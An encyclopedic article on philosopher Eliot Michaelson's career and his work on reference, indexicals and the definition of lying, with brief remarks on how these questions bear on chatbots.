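# Eliot Michaelson: career and work on reference, lying and machine-generated speech

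## Career, posts and collaborators

Eliot Michaelson is Professor of Philosophy at King's College London. He works in the philosophy of language, mainly on how words refer to things and on lying and other insincere speech. Since 2019 he has also written with colleagues about fake news, retweeting and online communication. In 2022 he and three co-authors published a chapter on whether machines can manipulate people.

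Michaelson's work on reference and lying bears on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. People already say that a chatbot lied to them, or that it meant a different John Smith. Philosophers developed their accounts of lying and reference for human speakers, who have beliefs and intentions, and it is an open question how much of those accounts applies to machines. Michaelson has spent most of his career on human speakers and has written far less about machines, so readers will often have to work out for themselves what his theories imply for chatbots.

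### Reference, assertion, lying and intentional states

Reference is the relation between a word, as someone uses it on an occasion, and the thing it picks out. When a customer in a bakery points at a loaf and asks for "that one", her words refer to the loaf. An hour later, another customer uses the same words to refer to a bun. What the words refer to might depend on what the customer has in mind, where she points, or what the baker would naturally take her to want. Usually these agree, but Michaelson has worked longest on cases where they conflict.

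An assertion is the speech act of putting something forward as true. "The last train leaves at ten" is normally an assertion, but not when an actor says it on stage, because the actor is not putting it forward as true.

A common starting definition of lying is asserting what one believes to be false. Suppose a host thinks the last train leaves at ten and tells a guest that it leaves at midnight. By this definition he has lied, even if the railway has changed the timetable and the train does leave at midnight. Philosophers dispute whether a liar must also intend to deceive.

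An intentional state is a state that represents or is about something, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. Believing that there is milk in the fridge and wishing that there were are both intentional states. The term is broader than the everyday "intentional", which means "on purpose".

Lying, by definition, requires believing that what one asserts is false. If a chatbot has no beliefs and gives the guest the wrong time, it has produced a falsehood but has not lied, and anyone who still wants to call it a lie has to change the definition. A similar difficulty arises for reference if "that one" refers to the loaf because the speaker intends it to. These points follow from the definitions and leave open whether chatbots have beliefs or intentions.

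### Education and posts

Michaelson took an Associate of Arts degree at Deep Springs College, a very small two-year college in California, in 2001, and a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of Chicago in 2005, according to his King's College London staff profile, *Professor Eliot Michaelson*. He told the magazine 3:AM that he became a philosopher mostly by chance. He started college wanting to lead a useful life but had no idea how, and he tried mathematics, physics, history, anthropology, photography and creative writing. In philosophy he found people discussing concerns he was only starting to be able to put into words.

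He then went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he earned a master's degree in 2008 and a doctorate in 2013. David Kaplan and Sam Cumming jointly supervised his dissertation, *This and That*, which sets out a theory of how names and demonstratives refer. Demonstratives are words such as "this" and "that". Kaplan is a central figure in the study of indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose referent shifts with the context of use. According to *This and That* (Michaelson 2013), Kaplan's work led philosophers and linguists to look for theories of what particular uses of a sentence mean in context, in addition to what the sentence means in general. Such a theory must explain what fixes the referent of a name or a "that" on a given occasion. The dissertation proposes that the speaker's intentions fix it, within limits set by the conventions for each kind of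 word.

According to the dissertation's acknowledgements, Mark Greenberg, the third committee member from the UCLA philosophy department, had been teaching Michaelson since Michaelson's first year at Deep Springs. Edward Keenan taught him formal methods in linguistics, so well, Michaelson jokes, that the dissertation has basically no formalism. Jeff King, an outside member of the committee, helped him improve arguments against King's own views.

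The Mellon Foundation and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) supported the last year of the work with a dissertation fellowship. According to the ACLS project summary, *Eliot Michaelson*, the standard theory explains reference by the object a speaker has in mind, but people can be so confused about their surroundings that they have no single object in mind and still manage to refer to something. Michaelson proposed that a speaker's mental states are structured like a plan, and that attention to this structure lets one identify the referent despite the confusion.

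Michaelson was already working on lying before he finished his dissertation. Its list of presentations includes a talk called "Lying and Content I", which he gave three times between April and June 2011, and one called "The Lying Test", which he gave at Cornell University in November 2012. The dissertation also connects lying with reference. One chapter deals with what he calls "sneaky" uses of names and demonstratives, in which a speaker tries to deceive her listener about the content of what she is saying.

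After UCLA, he spent 2013–14 at McGill University as a Mellon Postdoctoral Fellow and then joined King's. He was a Lecturer there in the summer of 2017 and a Professor by April 2026. He regularly teaches philosophy of language and environmental ethics. *The Vagaries of Reference*, one of his papers on names, appeared without his usual university affiliation. He explains in the paper that he omitted it because he wrote and revised the work during successive waves of strikes in British higher education.

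The 2017 date comes from publicity for *Philosophy Time*, a web series of short interviews with philosophers that Michaelson made with the actor James Franco. They met at UCLA, where Michaelson was a teaching assistant in one of Franco's classes (Tubefilter 2017). They recorded interviews of about forty-five minutes and cut each down to one or two short segments for a general audience. In the first episode, Liz Camp of Rutgers University talked about metaphor.

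In April 2026 King's College London announced that Michaelson had won a Major Research Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research. The trust awarded twenty-seven of these fellowships in that round, three of them to philosophy professors. His project is called "Meaning and Dissembling", and "dissembling" is his umbrella term for lying, misleading and using strategic ambiguity. According to King's College London's *Eliot Michaelson awarded Leverhulme Fellowship* (2026), he intends to argue that a capacity for sophisticated dissembling is what sets human communication apart from the signalling of other animals. The dominant view is that cooperation distinguishes human communication.

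### Collaborators on reference and lying

Michaelson co-wrote the entry on reference in the online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with Marga Reimer, a philosopher of language. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Eliot Michaelson* lists Reimer first on the 2014 version, Michaelson first on the 2019 version and Michaelson alone on the 2024 version, which suggests that he gradually took the entry over. The entry is a survey, and its 2019 version ends with the reasons philosophers have given for doubting that the reference relation exists.

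Andreas Stokke has been Michaelson's main collaborator on lying. They edited the volume *Lying: Language, Knowledge, Ethics, and Politics* (2018) and wrote its introduction together, and Michaelson contributed a chapter, "The Lies We Tell Each Other Together". In 2021 they published another joint chapter, "Lying, Deception, and Epistemic Advantage", in a handbook on the social and political philosophy of language. Michaelson also wrote alone on lying and testimony for *The Oxford Handbook of Lying* (2019). Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of learning something by being told it, so the topic includes the listener's side of a lie as well as the liar's.

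Michaelson and Jonathan Cohen published an article on the answering machine paradox in 2013 and one on colour perception in 2021. The paradox is that someone who says "I am not here now" face to face seems bound to say something false, yet the same words in a recorded greeting strike the caller as true. Besides language and colour, Michaelson's interests include the nature of skill, on which he published a paper with Michael Brownstein in 2016, and the ethics of eating.

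### Collaborators on online speech and machines

Michaelson has written about online speech with Jessica Pepp and Rachel Sterken. Pepp, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, wrote her UCLA doctorate on reference, as Michaelson did. She finished it in 2012, and he thanks her in his dissertation. She later wrote a chapter for the volume on lying that he edited with Stokke. Sterken, who is at the University of Hong Kong, co-edited the handbook in which the second chapter by Michaelson and Stokke appeared.

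The three first wrote together about fake news. "What's New About Fake News?" came out in 2019, and they followed it with "Why We Should Keep Talking about Fake News", according to Jessica Pepp's staff page at Uppsala University. They have since written about retweeting, the ways people resist knowledge in public conversations and, in "Fake News and Fictional News" (2024), how fake news compares with fiction.

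One of the two research grants that ran alongside this work was "New Frontiers of Speech: Philosophy of Language in the Information Age", which the Swedish Research Council funded and Pepp led from 2020 to 2022. The project was motivated by the idea that online and digital media might force philosophers to rethink or replace some basic notions, such as communicative intentions and the context of use. Uppsala University's *New Frontiers of Speech* describes three parts of the project, on what expressions mean, what gives them those meanings, and what speakers do with them. Michaelson's dissertation falls under the second topic, which philosophers call metasemantics.

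The Research Council of Norway funded a project at the University of Oslo from August 2020 to July 2024, with Michaelson and Pepp as its outside partners. The central question was whether new technology has changed linguistic meaning and communication so fundamentally that philosophers must revise their theories, a position the project called Revisionism. Some narrower questions concerned hashtags, hyperlinks and what counts as an assertion online. Another was about the "speech" of bots and AIs: "can they lie or mislead?" (University of Oslo, *About the project*). This is the plainest link between Michaelson's own subjects and AI, but it is a question in a project plan, and his partnership does not commit him to an answer.

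The work he did publish on machines in those years concerns manipulation. Pepp, Sterken, Michaelson and the philosopher Matthew McKeever wrote "Manipulative Machines" for *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), a collection edited by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk. The chapter defends an account of manipulation on which the manipulator need not have any intentions. It may well have started at a workshop in early 2021, which PhilPeople lists among events connected with Michaelson. The workshop's title is almost the same as the one Pepp's staff page gives for the book before it came out. A popular version of the chapter, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), begins from the common complaint that social media platforms and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, are manipulating their users.

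Pepp and Sterken have since worked more on AI than Michaelson has. Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2024) advertised a talk Pepp gave in May 2024 on whether the apparent meaning of a language model's answers is an illusion. PhilEvents' *Is AI Deception Deception* (2024) lists her and Sterken, but not Michaelson, as invited speakers at a workshop in Gothenburg that November on whether deception by AI systems is really deception. Sterken and the philosopher Herman Cappelen are also editing a book on communication with AI, as the *Publications* page of her research centre shows. Michaelson's co-authors' conclusions about language models are not evidence of his own.

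## What determines what a word refers to

Two colleagues both know two men called Boris: an old friend who has never held office, and the former British Prime Minister. One colleague remarks that Boris likes to party. Whether her remark is true depends on which Boris she is talking about, and it is not obvious what determines that. The example comes from *Reference* (2003), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey entry, which Michaelson last revised in 2024.

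One theory is that a name refers to whoever fits a description the speaker has in mind, such as "the former Prime Minister". The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone without knowing a description that fits only that person. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask a question about him by asking who Feynman is, although "a physicist" fits many people. Kripke proposed instead that a name's reference depends on its causal history. Someone gives an object a name, which philosophers call a baptism, and other people pick the name up and pass it on. Later uses of the name refer to the object that was originally given it.

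Causal history does little to explain what "I" and "now" refer to, since their referents change with the speaker and the moment. A convention of the language seems to determine what these words refer to. There is no obvious simple rule for "this" and "that", and many philosophers appeal to the speaker's intentions. Michaelson has drawn on all three answers. In his 3:AM interview he calls himself "an unreformed causal theorist" about names, but he also worries that the long argument over names has distracted philosophers from asking whether all words refer in the same way.

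### Kaplan's rule and the answering machine

David Kaplan gave each indexical a "character", a rule that determines its referent from the context of use. "I" refers to the speaker or writer, "here" to the place and "now" to the time. The speaker's state of mind makes no difference, so a man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I".

Kaplan represents a context as an agent *a*, a place *p*, a time *t* and a possible world *w*. He admits only "proper" contexts, in which *a* is at *p* at *t* in *w*. "I am here now" is true in a context if *a* is at *p* at *t* in *w*, so it is true in every proper context. On this account, "I am not here now" is false whenever anyone says it. Kaplan calls "I am here now" a logical truth, though it is not a necessary one, since someone who says it in a café could have stayed at home.

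Suppose Ana records "I am not here now" in her flat at nine on Monday morning. At three on Tuesday, while she is at work, a friend rings and hears the greeting. If the context is the recording, the agent is Ana, the place is her flat and the time is Monday at nine. She was there, so the sentence is false. If the context is the playback, the time is Tuesday at three. Her absence then makes the sentence true, but it also makes the context improper, so Kaplan's theory excludes that context. Yet the friend takes the message to be true and correctly concludes that Ana is out.

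Sidelle's *The Answering Machine Paradox* (1991) gave the puzzle its usual name. Kaplan had already noticed the difficulty and put it aside in a footnote about "special uses". Philosophers can solve it either by changing Kaplan's rules or by keeping them and explaining why callers take a false sentence to be true. Cohen and Michaelson surveyed the debate in *Indexicality and the Answering Machine Paradox* (2013), and Michaelson then published his own answer.

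### New devices, new conventions

In *Shifty Characters* (2014), Michaelson sorts contexts into types according to the channel that carries the message, and lets the rules for what a word refers to differ from type to type.

| Type of context | "I" | "here" | "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | the speaker | place of speaking | time of speaking |
| Answering machine | the owner of the line | place of playback | time of playback |
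| Postcard | the author | place of writing | time of writing |

Formally, he adds the type to Kaplan's list as a fifth item. Ana's greeting is now straightforward, because she owns the line, the machine plays the greeting in her flat on Tuesday at three, and she is not there. "I am here now" is still true in every face-to-face context, so Kaplan's logical truth holds in a weaker form.

Michaelson explains how such rules arise by drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a convention develops when people repeatedly need to coordinate and have more than one equally good way of doing it. When answering machines were new, "now" could have referred to the time of recording or the time of playback. Once most people used it for the time of playback, anyone who did otherwise risked being misunderstood. That choice is hard to imagine in hindsight, so Michaelson borrows a newer case from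 Brett Sherman, the video will. A person recording one can say that today she met her lawyer, or that today her family received a phone call asking them to come to the lawyer's office. Both sound natural, although "today" is the day of recording in the first and the day of viewing in the second, and no convention has yet settled which day the word should refer to.

Cohen's own theory departs less from Kaplan's. "I" refers to whoever originally produced the words, while "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of each "tokening", which includes each playback. This works well for Ana but badly for Michaelson's friend Tarek, who writes "It is beautiful here now" on a postcard. If each reading of the card is a tokening, Tarek's sentence is about the weather where and when the card is read. Cohen replied that "here" and "now" are not indexicals on postcards, and that the place and date marked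 on the card might supply their referents. But if Tarek forgets to post the card for several weeks and the weather turns, the postmark gives the wrong date, and Cohen would have to count a true sentence as false.

Stefano Predelli argues that the speaker's intentions determine the context, so "now" refers to the time of each call because Ana intends it to. Michaelson objects that this theory gives speakers too much control over what their words refer to. Suppose his office-mate is ill and her students are waiting outside. He opens the door and shouts "I am not here now", intending her to be the agent of the context. On Predelli's account, he has said something true about her. Predelli can reply that what listeners take from an utterance is a poor guide to what it means. But callers' understanding of recorded greetings was the reason for abandoning Kaplan's rules, so the reply defeats both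 the objection and the case for Predelli's theory.

The remaining option is to keep Kaplan's rules and say that Ana's greeting is literally false and merely implies something true. Michaelson applies the philosopher Paul Grice's test that a speaker can cancel what she merely implies without contradicting herself. For example, someone who says "They had a kid and got married" suggests an order, but can coherently add "not in that order." Eliot sounds contradictory, however, if he says in his recorded greeting that he is not here right now but that Eliot is at home at the time of the call. Michaelson adds that a caller who doesn't take "now" to mean the time of the call has failed to understand the sentence, rather than missed a hint.

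Other philosophers still defend Kaplan's rules in different ways. Connolly treats the greeting as a game of make-believe in which Ana is speaking from her end of the line during the call. Grice's test does not obviously apply to this proposal, though the point about basic understanding does. In *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, Briciu (2024) defends the view that the machine lets Ana make an utterance at a distance, much as other devices let people act at a distance. Neither of Michaelson's two arguments applies to Briciu's view.

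Michaelson's own theory has trouble with an answering-machine greeting that runs "I am here now, of course, but not when you're hearing this." The sentence contradicts itself under his answering-machine rule, yet callers understand it. Michaelson replies that it is contradictory, but that callers repair it by falling back on the more basic face-to-face rule, and that the need for repair makes it funny. This reply is plausible for a joke, but a card on an office door that reads "I am not here now, back at two" is harder to explain. The card is handwritten, like a postcard, but its "now" refers to the time of reading rather than the time of writing. Michaelson calls his list of types provisional and could add another for such cards. But the purpose of the message would then distinguish the card from the postcard, so the channel alone would no longer determine the rule.

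Philosophers still debate the puzzle. Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, starts from the simple view that "now" picks out the time of the speech act, and finds that answering machines are a counterexample. He agrees with Michaelson, however, that no special rule for "now" applies when a history teacher says "And now Caesar crosses the Rubicon". Both explain this use through pragmatics, the study of how speakers exploit what words conventionally mean.

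### Humpty Dumpty and the limits of intention

The reference of a demonstrative such as "that" seems to depend on the speaker's intentions, because pointing is too imprecise and people often use the word without pointing. Kaplan came to hold that a demonstrative refers to whatever the speaker intends it to refer to. The worry about this view is named after Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who thinks he can make "glory" mean "a nice knock-down argument" by choosing to. A speaker who points at a picture of Boris Johnson cannot make "that" refer to a picture hidden in his desk drawer just by intending it to.

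In a harder case, also from Kaplan, a man has a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on the wall behind his desk. Someone swaps it for a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Without looking, the man points behind him and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." He intends to refer to the Carnap picture, but most philosophers think he has said something false about the Agnew one.

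In his dissertation, Michaelson argues that conventions limit what a speaker's intentions can make a word refer to, a view he calls the "constraint theory". The man at the desk intends to refer to his Carnap picture and also to the picture behind him, and does not realise that these are different pictures. By convention, when a speaker points, "that" can refer only to something in the region he points at. This rules out the Carnap picture, so the man's "that" refers to the Agnew picture. Michaelson also rejects the theory that a demonstrative refers to whatever is most salient, partly because speakers can exploit what is salient to deceive.

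Followers of Grice think the speaker's intention itself limits what she can refer to. On their view, to refer to something is to intend one's audience to identify it, partly by recognising that intention. A speaker cannot sensibly expect a listener to identify a picture in a closed drawer, so she cannot refer to it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions this view, because a speaker who wrongly believed that listeners could read her mind whenever she said "that" would have all the intentions it requires. She could then refer to anything. Michaelson's main objection, however, concerns speakers who are not confused.

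### Sneaky reference

Kripke distinguished speaker's reference, what the speaker means to pick out, from semantic reference, what the words themselves pick out in that context. A guest who asks about "the man drinking the martini" may mean a man who is actually drinking water. That man is the speaker's referent, though the words do not fit him. Michaelson's argument concerns semantic reference, on which the truth of an utterance depends. He calls it "literal reference" by preference, because Kripke thought convention alone settled semantic reference and Michaelson disagrees.

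Michaelson, in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, Sneaky Reference* (2022), argues that Grice's followers must deny something people can plainly do. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. On the Gricean view, a speaker refers to an object only if she intends her audience to identify that object.
2. She does not intend this if she expects them to miss the object and deliberately passes up an easy way to make it clear.
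3. So, on that view, nobody can knowingly refer to one thing while expecting the audience to take her to mean another.
4. But people do exactly that.
5. So the Gricean view is false.

Michaelson supports the fourth step with an example. Two colleagues at an investment bank have just received enormous bonuses, and one asks the other what he did with his. The second colleague points through the window at a cluster of parked cars and says, "I bought that." The cluster contains a McLaren F1, several nondescript cars and the lightly used Toyota Camry that he bought. He knows she will think of the McLaren, and he wants to trick her without lying. Michaelson holds that "that" refers to the Camry and that the remark is true but highly misleading. On the Gricean view, "that" refers to the McLaren and the remark is false.

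Judgments about lying support this verdict. If the banker had said something he believed false, intending to deceive, nearly every philosopher would call it a lie, yet most people do not think he lied. Michaelson bases this last claim on extensive informal polling rather than controlled tests, and he invites readers who judge the case differently to treat his conclusion as conditional.

A defender of Grice might say that these judgments are mistaken, and that people let the banker off because he has a good excuse. Michaelson tests this with a second example. A man tells a colleague that Sam is having lunch at the cafeteria. There are two Sams, one she likes and one she finds annoying, and only the annoying one is at lunch. He means the annoying Sam, but hopes his colleague will go expecting the other, eat with the annoying one and come to like her, so that both can join his Dungeons & Dragons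 game. In a second version, everything is the same except that he means the Sam she likes, so what he says is false and he has plainly lied. His excuse is just as good as before, since he can still claim to have meant the other Sam, so it cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently.

Another defence is that the banker may be able to intend his colleague to identify the Camry as long as he does not think it impossible that she will. Michaelson answers that allowing intentions this weak would bring back the Humpty Dumpty problem. The banker would also intend her to identify the McLaren, so his one word would have two referents.

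The best defence of Grice's view accepts that result but holds that the banker refers to both cars, overtly to the McLaren and covertly, as if talking to himself, to the Camry. Michaelson denies that the banker is talking to himself, because he is addressing his colleague and going on record with her, in a way she cannot see through. Michaelson also argues that we need only the covert referent, since it explains why the remark is true and why it is not a lie. He grants that this does not prove that only one notion of meaning is worth having. The concession matters because the trick works only if the colleague thinks of the McLaren, so a full account of what the banker is doing has to mention his intention that she do so. Grice's followers can still say that he refers to the McLaren in some sense, but they can no longer use that sense to settle whether he told the truth.

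Michaelson proposes instead the Direct Expression View, on which to refer is to put a thought into words. The banker is thinking of the Camry, and the convention for "that" allows him to refer to anything relatively distant in the region he points at, including the Camry. So he refers to the Camry, whatever he expects his colleague to think. A speaker must commit to one of the interpretations her words allow, or she is "merely mouthing words". Michaelson compares this to a board game in which players hide their pieces under opaque cups. Everyone can see which territories a player occupies but not how many pieces are there, although there is a definite number.

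The natural objection is that meaning should help explain communication, and a meaning that no listener could recover can't do that. Michaelson replies that in cooperative talk the speaker's commitment is what the listener tries to work out, and that in uncooperative talk it still explains who has lied. He leaves the question of what it is to commit oneself to a claim for later work. That gap matters most for speakers, such as chatbots, whose mental states are in doubt.

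### How a name changes its referent

Intentions also cause trouble for the causal theory of names. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood his informants and passed the name on as the name of an island. He meant to use it as they did, so according to the causal theory it should still refer to the mainland, but today it clearly refers to the island.

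Michaelson defends the causal theory in *The Vagaries of Reference* (2022) by allowing baptisms that nobody intends. He distinguishes them from mere mistakes by what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat only because other singers took up the style. In the same way, a misuse of a name counts as a baptism if it turns out to be the first significant step towards a settled practice of using the name for the new object. Michaelson calls this view "Futurism". He takes no stand on whether the reference is indeterminate in the meantime or already settled by what happens later.

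In a simplified version of the history, Michaelson credits the baptism to Diogo Dias, a Portuguese captain who reached the island around 1500 and identified it from maps based on Polo's description. Polo had never perceived the island and had no other way of thinking about it. Michaelson doubts that people can name something that nobody can yet think about.

This causal theory can be combined with the Direct Expression View, on which a speaker's thought determines which Sam she refers to. History could determine who bears a name, while the speaker's thought selects among the bearers. Michaelson is inclined instead to divide names more finely, so that no other Eliot shares his. The speaker's state of mind would then determine which of several identical-sounding names she had used.

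### One kind of reference or several

Michaelson's papers with the philosopher Ethan Nowak begin by criticising rival theories. Some philosophers hold that a demonstrative refers only to what an idealised listener could work out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reference*, Nowak and Michaelson argued against such views in 2021. They also criticise salience theories, arguing that what is salient to the speaker may not be salient to the listener. If the theorist gives priority to one person's perspective, that person's understanding determines the reference, rather than salience.

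Their more surprising proposal is that reference depends on the question one is asking as well as on the context. In the Carnap and Agnew case, a half-asleep listener might think the speaker means a picture of Boris Johnson in the newspaper. One can ask what the speaker took himself to refer to, or what the listener took him to refer to. But if two onlookers had bet on whether the speaker would say something true, settling the bet would seem to require an answer that neither the speaker's understanding nor the listener's supplies. This pluralism is slightly at odds with the attack on Grice, because it allows a question to which the McLaren is the right answer.

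The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has moved in the same direction. Michaelson took over updating it from Reimer in 2014 and is now the sole author because, according to an editor's note, nothing substantive of hers remains. The 2014 version concentrated on how words attach to things and ended with philosophers who deny that reference is a substantial relation. The current version also covers how far reference can depend on a speaker's private states, and its closing section adds pluralism as an option.

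It does not choose among description, causal history, convention and intention, and it notes that they can overlap. It is less critical of the theory held by Grice's followers than Michaelson's own paper is, saying it is "too soon to write off" that theory. The largest question it leaves open is what a theory of reference is for. Reference may be a single relation between words and things that explains why sentences are true or false. Or it may be only a convenient label for whatever a name or a "that" contributes to the truth of a sentence, in which case names, "I" and "that" need not have anything deeper in common.

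## What makes an utterance a lie

Michaelson's case against Grice's followers relied on the judgment that the banker who pointed at his Camry had not lied. Whether that is right depends on what lying is. Most philosophers start from a definition that goes back to Augustine. In the version given in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying*, Emanuel Viebahn's review of the volume that Michaelson edited with Andreas Stokke, a speaker lies to someone if and only if there is a proposition *p* such that:

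1. the speaker asserts *p* to that person,
2. the speaker believes that *p* is false, and
3. the speaker intends to deceive that person about *p*.

*The Lying Test* (Michaelson 2016) gives a clear example of a lie. A man steals and hides the cookies his colleague baked for their department. When she asks where they are, he replies, "Ralph took the cookies." He asserts this, believes it is false and wants her to believe it.

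Suppose instead that he had seen Ralph carrying a box and jumped to the wrong conclusion. His words would still be false, but he would be mistaken rather than lying, because he would believe them. On the traditional definition, a true statement can still be a lie, as when the host unwittingly gave his guest the right time for the last train. Many people resist that verdict. In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri ran three experiments and concluded that a lie does have to be false. Michaelson thinks this disagreement matters little. People who think a lie must be false will generally call such a remark an attempted lie, and he invites them to read "lie" as "lie or attempted lie" throughout.

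The assertion condition separates lying from misleading. Levc (2024), in *Deception, the Lying-Misleading Distinction, and Strategic Subject-Change*, borrows a case from Viebahn in which someone asks a doctor about a patient who has recently died. If the doctor answers "He is fine", he lies. If he instead answers "The last time I saw him, he was fine", he is trying just as hard to deceive, but he may be telling the truth. In that case, he misleads his listener without asserting anything he believes false.

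For a similar reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring is not lying by wearing it, provided that wearing a ring is not making a statement. Some philosophers would loosen the condition that a lie must be a statement. Viebahn thinks a doctored photograph can be a lie. Others think a speaker can lie by taking a falsehood for granted, as a bachelor might when he tells a salesman that he will have to ask his wife.

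### Lies that fool nobody

The intent to deceive is the hardest condition to defend. Thomas Carson described a student who has cheated in an exam. The dean has conclusive evidence but, for fear of lawsuits, punishes only students who confess. The student knows this and tells the dean, "I did not cheat." Most people who consider the case think he is lying without intending to deceive the dean. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. In *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Krstic (2021) explains that the liar lacks this intention because he thinks the other person already knows the truth. His example is a gambler who denies gambling when his wife has caught him with that afternoon's betting tickets.

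Carson and Roy Sorensen published the influential cases in 2006 and 2007, and most recent definitions of lying do not require an intent to deceive. Several chapters in the 2018 volume bear on whether dropping that requirement was right. Ishani Maitra thinks the student who denies cheating is not lying, because he asserts nothing and is closer to an actor delivering a line. She argues that a real assertion is open to the challenge "How do you know that?", which would be a strange thing to ask the student. Viebahn replies that it is strange only because the student obviously knows whether he cheated. If a professor told the dean that the student had not cheated, the challenge would be appropriate, even if everyone in the room knew the truth.

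Jennifer Lackey argues that the student deceives in another way. He conceals evidence by withholding the confession that the dean needs, even though he cannot hope to be believed. Sorensen's chapter offers a possible counterexample in people who falsely confirm, when installing software, that they have read the terms of service. They don't suppose that the computer has a mind to deceive or to conceal anything from. Lackey could answer that they are addressing the company, whose lawyers might rely on that click. Katherine Hawley argues that coerced statements are not lies, which would rule out some of Sorensen's earlier examples, set in totalitarian states. The student is under pressure too, but nobody is forcing him to deny anything, and his case remains the best reason for dropping the intent to deceive from the definition of lying.

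A definition of lying that drops the intention to deceive needs another condition, or it will count every ironic remark as a lie. Carson requires that the speaker warrant the truth of what he says. Don Fallis objected that someone can lie without giving a warrant, for example by beginning with "I am not 100% sure, but". Fallis proposed instead that a liar believes he is in a conversation where the rule is to assert only what one believes. Stokke objects that ironic speakers break that rule too, without lying. Stokke's own definition starts from Robert Stalnaker's theory that to assert something is to propose adding it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted.

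### Fallis on deceit, Pepp on belief

*Lying* (Michaelson and Stokke 2018) opens with a historical overview of this work and groups its essays under language, knowledge, ethics and politics. The dispute over definition appears in more than one group. Hawley, Lackey and Sorensen are all placed under politics, although each also discusses what a lie is. The language part opens with Fallis and Jessica Pepp, who criticise different conditions for lying.

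In his chapter, Fallis asks what a deceptive lie is. He had already argued in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that, even with bald-faced lies set aside, the traditional definition is wrong about ordinary lies, which are meant to deceive. One difficulty is that it requires the deception to be about *p* itself. Suppose a manager knows that her clerk is leaking documents, and the clerk does not know that she knows. She tells him, "Nobody here is leaking anything." She cannot expect him to believe that, but she wants him to think that *she* believes it, so that he will feel safe. Levc reports that most philosophers either class such cases as misleading rather than lying or read the deceit condition broadly enough to include them. The broad reading seems better, since the manager has stated a plain falsehood.

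In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, Pepp examines what it is to say something one believes to be false, which nearly everyone else treats as the easy part of defining a lie. In one of her cases, Sue sees a man from behind on the bus with a bag of beach gear and thinks he is skipping work. The man is her rival Tom, but she doesn't recognize him. Later, having just seen Tom at his desk, she tells her boss that Tom has skipped work to go to the beach. There is a sense in which Sue believes, of Tom, that he has skipped work, yet she is plainly lying when she says it.

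Pepp uses a truth serum case to argue that whether a speaker is lying does not depend on what she believes about her own statement. A jewel thief wrongly thinks her interrogators have given her a drug that will make true statements seem false to her as she utters them. She tries to lie anyway, naming a place where she does not believe the jewels are. She has lied, even though she thinks her statement is probably true. In the reverse case, a witness who wrongly thinks she has taken a "liar serum" does her best to be honest. She expects her statement to be false, but she is not lying.

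These cases suggest that a liar is someone who intends to say something false. That is true of a person who wants to keep the guards away from an escaped friend and will name any place where he isn't. It is not obviously true of someone who falsely boasts of having earned a PhD at the age of ten but would be just as content if the boast were true. Pepp concludes that an account of lying may first require an account of what it is to do something intentionally. Readers might distrust their judgments about the serums because those cases are so exotic, but Sue's case is harder to dismiss. Whether chatbots can lie probably also depends on the belief condition.

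### The lying test

In *The Lying Test*, Michaelson uses judgments about lying as evidence for what sentences mean. Theorists of meaning usually rely on judgments of truth and falsity, which often conflict. People disagree over whether "France is hexagonal" is true, and philosophers disagree over what would make "Chocolate is tasty" true. But nobody thinks that someone who sincerely says either sentence is lying.

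Grice's cancellation test, which Michaelson used against some theories of the answering machine, is of limited use. Someone can say "John picnicked on a bank, but he did not picnic on a riverbank" without contradiction, but she is clarifying which kind of bank she meant, not cancelling a hint. A philosopher who holds that "and" sometimes means "and then" can treat "They had a kid and got married, but not in that order" in the same way, so the test cannot refute him.

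Michaelson instead looks for a side effect of literal meaning. A speaker who makes a literal statement commits herself to its content and cannot deny it without contradicting herself. Accusing her of lying normally means holding her to that commitment. He finds the same idea in American perjury law. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury.

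For the test, Michaelson assumes only a sufficient condition for lying, not a full definition: a speaker lies if her sentence literally means *p*, she believes *p* is false, and she intends to deceive her listener about *p*. Bald-faced lies are consistent with this assumption because it allows for other ways of lying. So if a speaker believes *p* is false and intends to deceive her listener about *p*, but is *not* lying, then *p* is not part of what her sentence literally means.

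Suppose a speaker says "John went to France" knowing that John did not go to Paris, but expecting her listener to assume he did and intending to create that false belief. She has been deceptive but has not lied. If the sentence literally meant that John went to Paris, she would have lied, because she would have said something she believed false in order to deceive. The sentence therefore cannot literally mean that. The test does not rule out that it means John went to France, since she believes he did. Only judgments that someone did not lie are useful here. If she had lied, the falsehood might have been in the sentence's literal meaning or only suggested by it, since Michaelson leaves open whether people can lie by suggestion.

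So far the test has confirmed what most theorists already thought, but Michaelson also uses it more ambitiously, to challenge Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions. On that theory, "The F is G" means that there is exactly one F and that it is G. Suppose that at a party, Mr X's friend is drinking water from a martini glass, while a man X dislikes is drinking a martini from a flask. X knows this, but Ms Y does not. X wants to draw her attention to his friend and says, "The man drinking the martini is a friend of mine." Michaelson thinks, plausibly, that X has not lied. But on Russell's theory the sentence means that the one martini drinker is X's friend, which X believes is false. Russell's defenders therefore have to say that X does not intend to deceive Y about that.

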